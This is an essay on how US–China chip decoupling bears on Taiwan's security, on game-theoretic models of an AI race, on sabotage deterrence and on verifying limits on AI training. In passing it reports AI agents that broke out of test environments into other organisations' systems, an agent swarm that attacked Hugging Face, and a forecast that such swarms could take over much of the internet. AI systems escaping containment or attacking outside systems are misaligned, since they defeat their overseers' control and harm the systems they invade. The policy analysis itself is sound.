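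Building chip factories in the United States doesn't by itself end its dependence on Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, warns that chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). TSMC plans to do some of this packaging in Arizona eventually. Tung expects the Arizona plants to start making 2-nanometre chips only around 2030, while Taiwan's were due to start in late 2025. AI systems also need many parts besides the main chip, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

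The 1% forecast understates China's capacity because the definition narrowly excludes SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, which Huawei uses for AI. Still, Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, compared with 74% for the United States. They cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

### What Beijing would lose

The journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* divides the idea into two claims. One is that China won't invade because it would lose its own chip supply. The other is that it won't invade because the United States and others might fight to protect theirs. Export controls mainly weaken the first deterrent, while new factories in Arizona mainly weaken the second.

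If Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, a war would cut them off from the best chips at once. Pham and Scholten explain that capturing the factories wouldn't help, because TSMC's most advanced lines need Japanese chemicals, mostly American design software, and Dutch lithography machines that contain German light sources and optics. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the machines remotely. Pham and Scholten point out that if TSMC needed nothing from abroad, its factories would be a reason to invade.

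China has much less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it already cannot buy from TSMC. The United States cut Huawei off from the company in 2020, so Huawei has had to rely on SMIC. In a war, China would still lose access to ordinary Taiwanese chips and to spare parts for the Western machines SMIC depends on, but its AI companies would already have done much of the work of adjusting to the loss of TSMC.

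Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the chip bans have made Taiwan less safe. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he argued that the bans had made China less dependent on the island while the American AI industry came to depend on it completely. He proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and even have their own designs made at TSMC, but tightening the ban on selling them chipmaking machines. The companies would then still have to rely on Taiwan for chips.

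Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026) that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. Missiles could do this without an invasion.

Pham and Scholten's point about foreign inputs doesn't resolve this, because an attacker who only wants to deprive the United States of chips doesn't need the factories to work afterwards. By their figures, the United States has about five times as much high-end AI computing power as China. If the US supply of chips stopped while China's computing power kept doubling every year, the ratio would fall to about 2.5 after one year, and China would catch up in a little over two years.

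That example makes China's position look better than it would be, because China's own factories need foreign parts, which would stop arriving, and the United States could attack the factories in return. Thompson's condition also doesn't hold now. Hsiao notes that most people put the American lead in AI at months, though its true size is hard to judge. A lead of a few months might still become decisive if AI progress were fast enough, and Chinese leaders would have to act on a guess about whether it would.

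Thompson, Pham and Scholten agree that Taiwan is safer when China needs Taiwanese chips, but they disagree about export controls. Thompson would tighten the ban on chipmaking machines. Pham and Scholten would narrow the controls and give them expiry dates, because they think broad controls push China to replace foreign suppliers. If they are right, Thompson's tighter ban would keep China dependent for only a few years.

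Beijing may not want to depend on foreign chips on any terms, as its restrictions on the H200 suggest. According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories to make their advanced chips.

### What Washington would lose

As long as the United States depends on Taiwan for chips, a war there could halt much of its AI industry's expansion, so it has a strong reason to prevent one. Hsiao proposes using this dependence to make a business case to both Americans and Beijing for stability in the Taiwan Strait. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that TSMC's American plants strengthen the case, because they tie Taiwanese production more closely to the American economy and so give Washington more reason to avoid disruption.

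Goldstein (2026) worries about the same ties in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He says TSMC's investment may come to look like a large bribe and could help drag the United States into a war with a nuclear power that cares far more about Taiwan than most Americans do. Goldstein works at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. Its earlier paper, *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), argued that losing the chips would harm the United States far less than a great-power war would, and that the country should ease tensions with Beijing while it finds other suppliers.

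These writers largely agree that dependence makes the United States more likely to fight for Taiwan. They disagree about whether that keeps the peace, and a simple formula helps to show why:

P(US–China war) = P(China attacks Taiwan) × P(the United States joins if China attacks)

If the chance of an attack on Taiwan were 10% and the chance that the United States would join the war were 50%, the chance of a US–China war would be 5%. If deeper dependence raised the chance of joining to 80%, the chance of an attack would have to fall below 6.25% to make a US–China war less likely. That is a large drop to expect from deterrence, especially if Chinese planners already assume that the United States will join. In that case, a stronger American commitment would affect the decision to attack less than it would affect what happens afterward.

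Stratechery's *Trade, Tariffs, and Tech* points out that a war over Taiwan would destroy the island's chip production whoever won. After that, the United States could no longer save it by joining in. The threat to fight for chips is therefore most useful before a war, and Beijing can see that it makes least sense once one has begun. The United States would have other reasons to fight, such as its promises to Japan and its position in the western Pacific, but those don't depend on who makes the chips.

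If the United States could make enough chips at home, its government would be freer to stay out of a war over Taiwan. It is hard to say whether this lowers the risk of catastrophe. China might be more likely to attack because it expected less resistance, but an attack would also be less likely to turn into a war between nuclear powers.

### How much chips matter to Beijing

The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. China shelled islands that Taiwan held in 1954 and again in 1958. During the second crisis, American commanders drew up plans for nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, though Taiwan was then a poor country that exported sugar. TSMC was founded in 1987. *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025), an opinion article in the Taipei Times, argues from this history that the United States would defend Taiwan for its location even if the island made no chips.

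The article oversimplifies when it claims that Washington has wanted to keep the Chinese Communist Party out of Taiwan since 1945. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not give the Chinese Nationalist forces there military help, and he changed course only when the Korean War began that June. But neither decision had anything to do with semiconductors.

Chinese law and recent Chinese behaviour support the same conclusion. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for force if Taiwan secedes, if events occur that would lead to its secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. None of these conditions is economic, though leaders might not act as the law provides. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and stopped buying Taiwanese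 citrus fruit and some fish, but it went on buying chips. Dependence on Taiwanese chips seems to have affected which imports Beijing was willing to give up, but it didn't prevent the military display.

Hsiao adds that Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to Taiwan, and that Beijing wants unification regardless of the economic benefit. She argues that if China wanted the island for its chip factories, it would make little sense to plan an AI industry that does without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* concludes that American reliance on the chips gives Washington a major stake in peace but doesn't make a war between China and Taiwan less likely.

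The military odds probably matter more. An invasion force would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea at the narrowest point and land enough troops to hold the island. In war games that CSIS published in 2023, the United States and its allies usually defeated the invasion, but with heavy losses. Thompson is less confident that they would win, because China has more factories to replace lost weapons and would fight near its own coast. He also thinks China has held off partly because its position improves every year.

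Chips are also only part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cut China's output by about 17% in the first year, through lost trade and sanctions as well as lost chips. A government willing to accept that much damage over Taiwan is unlikely to be deterred by the loss of chips alone, though that loss could still change a close decision or lead the government to wait another year.

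This evidence counts against Thompson's worst case as well as the shield. If Beijing cares mainly about sovereignty, it has little reason to bomb the most valuable industry on an island it regards as its own, and risk nuclear war, just to slow American AI. It might do so if it believed American AI would soon put Taiwan permanently out of reach. Even then, Beijing would decide based on sovereignty and military odds, and attacking the chip industry would be a means of keeping Taiwan within reach.

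### Four combinations of dependence

The table sets out the incentives that come from advanced chips alone. "Dependent" means that a country would suffer seriously if Taiwan's factories stopped.

| | The United States is dependent | The United States is independent |
|---|---|---|
| **China is dependent** | An attack would hurt both countries' AI industries. Beijing has a reason to hold back, and Washington has a reason to fight. | An attack would hurt China's AI industry but not America's. Beijing has a reason to hold back, and Washington has less reason to fight. |
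| **China is independent** | An attack would hurt the American AI industry and spare China's. Beijing may even gain from one, and Washington has a reason to fight. | An attack would hurt neither AI industry much. Chips give Beijing no reason to hold back, and Washington has less reason to fight. |

Moving down either column makes an attack more attractive to Beijing without making the United States any less likely to join. On this reasoning, Chinese independence raises the risk of a US–China war whatever the United States does. American independence has an uncertain effect because it removes both a possible gain for Beijing and a reason for Washington to fight.

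The bottom-left case looks the most dangerous, and current policies are leading towards it. China is learning to do without TSMC because it has to and because its government wants it to. The United States is building its own plants but will probably need Taiwan well into the 2030s. Even if both countries eventually became independent of Taiwan, they would first spend years in that position. Thompson's plan would try to avoid this by keeping China dependent while the United States built more factories.

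The table leaves out how China would use the chips. If China could buy TSMC's best products, it might build better weapons and military AI, which would improve its odds in an invasion. Those odds probably influence Beijing more than the loss of chips does, so selling to China could make a war more likely even though China would have more to lose from one. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them. The case that chip controls endanger Taiwan is plausible but much weaker than it looks from the table alone.

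### When a cheaper war is a likelier one

Like decoupling in general, independence from Taiwan's chip factories could make a war over Taiwan less damaging but more likely. The expected harm from a war is its probability times the harm it would do.

Suppose a US–China war has a 10% chance of happening and would do the United States 100 units of economic damage, 20 of them from lost chips. The expected damage is 10 units. If American factories could replace half of the lost chips, the damage from a war would fall to 90 units, and the probability of war could rise to 11.1% before the expected damage exceeded 10. If they could replace all of the lost chips, the damage would fall to 80 units and the probability could rise to 12.5%. A government that cared only about its economy might reasonably accept full independence in chips even if it raised the chance of war to 12%, since the expected damage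 would still fall to 9.6 units.

The same choice looks worse to someone worried about catastrophe. If one such war in twenty became nuclear, the chance of a nuclear war would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, and spare chip factories would barely reduce the death toll. Independence could offset this increase only by making a war less likely to turn nuclear, for example if a government that no longer needed Taiwan's factories were more willing to accept a ceasefire.

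## How decoupling changes the race to build advanced AI

A country that expects advanced AI to bring a lasting advantage has a reason to build it before its rival does, and hurrying makes it more likely to lose control of what it builds. Developers who fear coming second are tempted to skimp on precautions. Testing a new model takes weeks, research on keeping AI under control uses chips and people that could otherwise make the next model more capable, and a company that holds back a model because it behaves strangely earns nothing from it in the meantime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

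Decoupling could make a race to build advanced AI more or less dangerous. Chip controls may give the leading country more time to be careful, but they may also make the two sides more hostile and leave each knowing less about the other.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

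- 1 for a team that wins and avoids a disaster
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a rival whose AI works, where e is the enmity between them

If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. How careful can the leader afford to be?

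1. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. The follower therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level, s, to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by reducing its own safety to overtake.

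If chip controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 33%. If they also raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance would return to 50%, and if they raised enmity to 1, it would be 60%. So in this model the controls reduce the chance of disaster only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

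The lead that matters is the lead over the second-best team. For an American AI company, that team is probably another American company, so holding China back doesn't widen the lead. Extra teams also make the race more dangerous when all the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. In a model of this case, with the highest enmity between teams and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

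Decoupling could also leave each country less sure of the other's progress, as fewer researchers move between them and fewer publish together. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. In the table, μ is the top of the range from which each team's capability comes. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 2, it gains half as much. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

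| μ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Decoupling would still leave each country knowing its own, so it would move the two countries from the last column of the table, where teams know everyone's capabilities, towards the one before it, where they know only their own. That raises the risk in the second row, lowers it in the third and fourth, and makes no difference in the first. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the danger comes when all of them happen to be weak. When they know everyone's, the leader cuts corners if a rival is close behind.

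Real governments also have to guess how far along their rivals are, and they may guess wrong. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In the paper's model, open information is usually safer than private information, except in a very decisive race, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly often think they are in that kind of race.

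Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team can cause a disaster. If a losing team's AI could also escape control, as in a weakest-link risk, that team's caution would matter just as much as the winner's.

### A race between governments

Nobody can wait in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two rival states that have the option to wait. The result depends on how much each state knows about the technology compared with the other, how much safety it has to give up for better performance, and how hostile the two states are to each other.

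In each period a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can use the technology with no risk of disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than have a disaster.

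Stafford and colleagues found that whether the race is most dangerous when the two states are level depends on the state that is behind. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that the state behind is sure to lose if it waits, and that using its best technology now brings an 11% chance of disaster.

| Chance that its technology wins | Enmity | Payoff from using it now | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
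| 19% | 0.3 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| 19% | 0.6 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| 4% | 0.6 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

The state gambles only in the second row, where it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning. In the full model, such a state becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also hurry to finish the race before the other side causes a disaster.

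This complicates the case for chip controls. They make the race safer if they leave China so far behind that taking risks to catch up is pointless, or if hostility is low enough that China can accept losing. Otherwise, China is behind, hostile and still able to compete, which gives it a reason to take those risks. The American lead is only months and each government treats the other as its main rival, so the present situation looks more like the second row than the third.

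Making AI safer can also make a disaster more likely, because states may then use systems they would otherwise have held back. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each use carries a risk of disaster below about 17%, and neither does if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk over the whole race. At higher enmity, states are more willing to use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. If decoupling makes the two countries more hostile and also stops safety methods from passing between them, it blocks those methods when they would do the most good.

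More enmity raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, while the other two factors can either raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to widen or close the gap.

### The argument that a lead buys safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of using chip controls to gain time. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries were level, each would have every reason to keep pushing ahead. Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States say that China would overtake a country that slowed down, and Amodei agreed. But he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

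A country can build a lead in AI by going faster, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to rely as far as possible on holding the rival back, but he admitted that the plan might not work.

He also argued that one law could address competition between American companies by binding them all. He saw nothing that could do the same for the United States and China, and expected agreements between them to make AI perhaps 10% safer. The argument therefore needs both controls to create the lead and domestic rules to make companies use it to improve safety. Without the rules, controls would just give several American companies more room to race each other.

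In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had shown what such systems might do. He thought a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

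The essay also asked Washington to ban sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a legal speed limit to stop AI from building its own successors without people. It also proposed keeping the export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from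 the controls whether or not anyone made good use of the time they provide, but that doesn't make the argument for them wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a two-year lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at a few months. If it were six months, using the same quarter of it for safety would provide about six weeks.

Parrack thinks the United States can still slow down without losing ground, because its real advantage is in computing power, where he puts its lead over China at nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. At that rate, the American company could match six months of its competitor's research in a little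 over three months and spend the remaining time on safety.

This works only while the advantage lasts and the company's discoveries stay secret. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing or distilling a model, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. He would use some of the extra time to improve the companies' security.

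### How large the gap in computing power could become

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Under the looser policy, the United States would let Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud firms. Under the stricter one, it would stop H200 sales and enforce its rules against smuggling and remote access.

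| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China greatly expands chip production | Gap in 2030 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030, China's own factories affect the gap about as much as American policy does.

Research speed also grows less than proportionally with computing power. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the computing power gives 1.9 times the speed fits a square-root relationship. If that held for whole countries, a sevenfold advantage in computing power would make American research 2.6 times as fast as China's, and a twelvefold advantage would make it 3.5 times as fast.

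The table also helps to explain the dispute between Amodei and Jensen Huang, who was chief executive of Nvidia until November 2026. Huang, whose company makes money from selling to China, argued that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. If he is right, and China expands its chip production only when the United States is strict, the gap in 2030 is five times under either policy, so the controls have gained nothing by that date. If China expands production whatever Washington does, as Rhodium Group expects it to try to, the gap is five times with strict controls and three times without. China's long record of trying to replace foreign chips favours this second comparison.

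Amodei accepted in the 2025 interview that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. If he is right, the 2027 column matters more than the other two. If advanced AI arrives slowly, or its effects build up over decades, Huang's argument is much stronger.

The United States also has more control over chips that Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies than over chips they own. A firm that owns enough chips can keep training new models, while a cloud company can cut off a tenant at once, though the tenant would keep any model it had already trained. So if Chinese firms rent much of their computing power from American companies under the looser policy, a fivefold gap leaves the United States with more control than the same gap would under the stricter policy.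 This is the strongest argument for keeping China dependent, but Beijing can also see this leverage and may refuse to rent.

### Whether past leads bought safety

A country may use the time a lead gives it to get further ahead. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a nuclear bomb. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the Manhattan Project, yet the project didn't slow down, and almost no one except Joseph Rotblat left it. Some of its physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed this was extremely unlikely, but Stafford and colleagues note that the worry persisted until the first test in July 1945.

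The years that followed fit the argument better. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and at first it built few bombs and gave the hydrogen bomb a low priority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Being ahead seems to have made the United States less hurried, though small postwar budgets explain the slow start better than any concern for safety.

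AI companies also have a mixed record. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release, at a time when no competitor had a better model. But midway through those six months it released ChatGPT, which set off a rush among its competitors. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the company never kept this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

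Anthropic says it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also doubts that a company reduces the danger by racing to the front to set a good example, since an example set from second place still has some effect.

Companies slowed down in 2026, though mostly because something had gone wrong. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, after its agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. He uses this to argue that the United States might lose nothing by moving at a steadier pace. The US government also caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June (Rasser, 2026, *America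 Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). But taking finished models out of use slows the development of new ones only if developers need the finished models for their research.

So a lead has sometimes allowed caution, but accidents and government pressure have done more to bring it about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would pursue the aims people intended. If so, the United States would probably use a longer lead to move faster unless Congress or the companies decided otherwise.

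### Whether controls persuade China that it is in a race

A person who thinks that a race is inevitable will see little harm in starting early. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether it is inevitable. They begin with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them:

| | The other country does not race | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **You do not race** | 3 | 0 |
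| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, which could steal its models, copy them or sabotage its work.

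They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance, because in the new table you still do better by racing if the other country races, and no worse if it doesn't. Their case depends on the further claim that your decision affects the other country's. Suppose the other country is 90% likely to race if you do. Racing then gives you an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Holding back gives you more if it lowers the chance that the other country races to below 60%. If that chance stays at 90%, holding back gives you only 0.3.

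The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so the 60% is an illustration. But it shows that the two sides need to argue about how far China's plans depend on what the United States does.

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think the United States and China were in a race to AGI. They noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were openly available to download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, took a similar view in October 2026. It found little public evidence that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and cited research that blames American companies and lobbyists for most of the talk of a race. It also took Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States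 wasn't racing consistently either.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and some of it is changing. China's draft controls on exporting AI, published in the same month, are a step towards the kind of secrecy whose absence the paper treats as reassuring. Still, if Chinese leaders haven't yet decided to race, convincing them that they must could do harm.

Chip controls may look like racing to China even if the country imposing them intends to develop AI slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by two priorities, which are not slowing yourself down and slowing your rival. Amodei's plan keeps only the second, but that is the one China can see most easily. American companies' promises to be careful are hard to check from outside, while a ban on chips takes effect at once. China could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to secure its lead before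 asking everyone to slow down.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to hold back China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat works only while the United States still has something to withhold. Controls already in force can still serve as a bargaining chip, but only if the United States is willing to lift them.

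### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed another way to stop a race. States would deter each other from trying to build superintelligent AI by threatening to wreck any project that came close. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin with secret sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort attack data centres with weapons. If every government expected such attacks, none would gain by rushing ahead.

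*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as worth studying but finds several weaknesses. Deterrence could slow progress for a time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let a developer work without huge data centres, which are easy targets. Cyber defences may improve until only missiles would work. Deterrence also requires each government to believe beforehand that the other would carry out its threat, but many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction.

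*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also says it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and says a government might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. So the threat of attack might be too weak to prevent a race early on, but dangerous later.

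Decoupling would make this kind of deterrence harder to manage. If one country supplies or rents computing power to the other, it can interrupt the other's project by stopping deliveries or closing an account. These are hostile acts, but they kill nobody and the supplier can reverse them. Once the other country relies on its own chips in its own data centres, the mildest remaining option is sabotage. Separate software may also be harder to break into, which would push a government that wants to stop the project towards force.

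Separation would also make mistakes more likely, because each side would know less about what the other was building. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has a forbidden project. If intelligence agencies detect a real project 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, two in three alarms are correct. If separation lowers the detection rate to 70% and raises the false alarm rate to 15%, only about one in three is correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would then usually be acting on a false one. Inspectors or monitoring devices built into chips could reduce such mistakes if both governments agreed to them.

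A rival facing a large lead is more tempted to strike early, because it gains nothing by waiting if it expects the lead to become permanent. If strict controls left the United States with 12 or 17 times as much computing power as China, China would also have fewer data centres to lose if the United States retaliated in kind.

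## What decoupling does to arms control and joint safety work

The United States and China could slow an AI race by agreement if each could check whether the other was complying. Decoupling makes checking harder, because a government can learn a good deal about a rival's AI programme from the companies that supply it. It may also leave fewer officials and scientists in the two countries who talk to each other.

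### Using the supply chain to limit AI

Several governments that want special rules for the most powerful AI models have chosen to identify them by the amount of computation used in training. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that a South Korean law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft American bill all set the threshold near 10²⁶ operations.

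Training on that scale is hard to hide. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 32,000 chips three months. They would use about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes.

Very few companies can supply so many chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC makes them, three companies make nearly all the memory they need, and only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. A government with authority over these companies can count the chips, decide who may buy them, and cut off buyers who break the rules. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that governments can find, count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

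Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building on this to create an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments halt the most advanced AI work everywhere. They rate the risk of war as low under such a halt, but high if the US government races for dominance or if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction the likely result of the current path. But someone less worried about extinction might still want governments to be able to halt the work. Barnett and Scher also list about 400 unanswered questions, including how long a country would need to start making its own AI chips.

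### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban training runs above a certain size. Inspectors could check compliance in three steps:

1. Chip factories and sellers report how many chips they have made and who bought them, and each country declares its data centres.
2. Inspectors confirm that the chips are where they should be. They can visit, or a trusted computer can send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
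3. The chip, or a device attached to it, keeps a record of its work, such as occasional fingerprints of the model it is training. The developer then has to show inspectors a training history that produces the same fingerprints.

The inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of the chips. If a country had a million registered chips and used 32,000 of them for a forbidden run, checking 100 chips at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 32,000.

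*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A cheating country would have to defeat several of these methods at once. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a determined cheat, so no government could rely on such a system today.

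### What is lost when China makes its own chips

Random checks work only on registered chips, because inspectors cannot sample a chip they don't know exists. The checks therefore depend on the production records in the first step.

Suppose China had 500,000 chips as powerful as the H200. If foreign suppliers' records accounted for all but 1% of them, China might have 5,000 hidden chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. If China made the chips itself and outsiders' estimates could be 20% too low, 100,000 hidden chips could complete the same run in a month.

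An error of that size is quite plausible. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some industry analysts expected several times as many.

A stricter treaty would need much better records. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the laws and drafts above. The 5,000 hidden chips could finish a run of that size in six days.

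The United States would also lose its simplest way to punish cheating, which is to stop deliveries. American companies could no longer build the monitoring features into China's chips, so Huawei or another Chinese designer would have to agree to do it.

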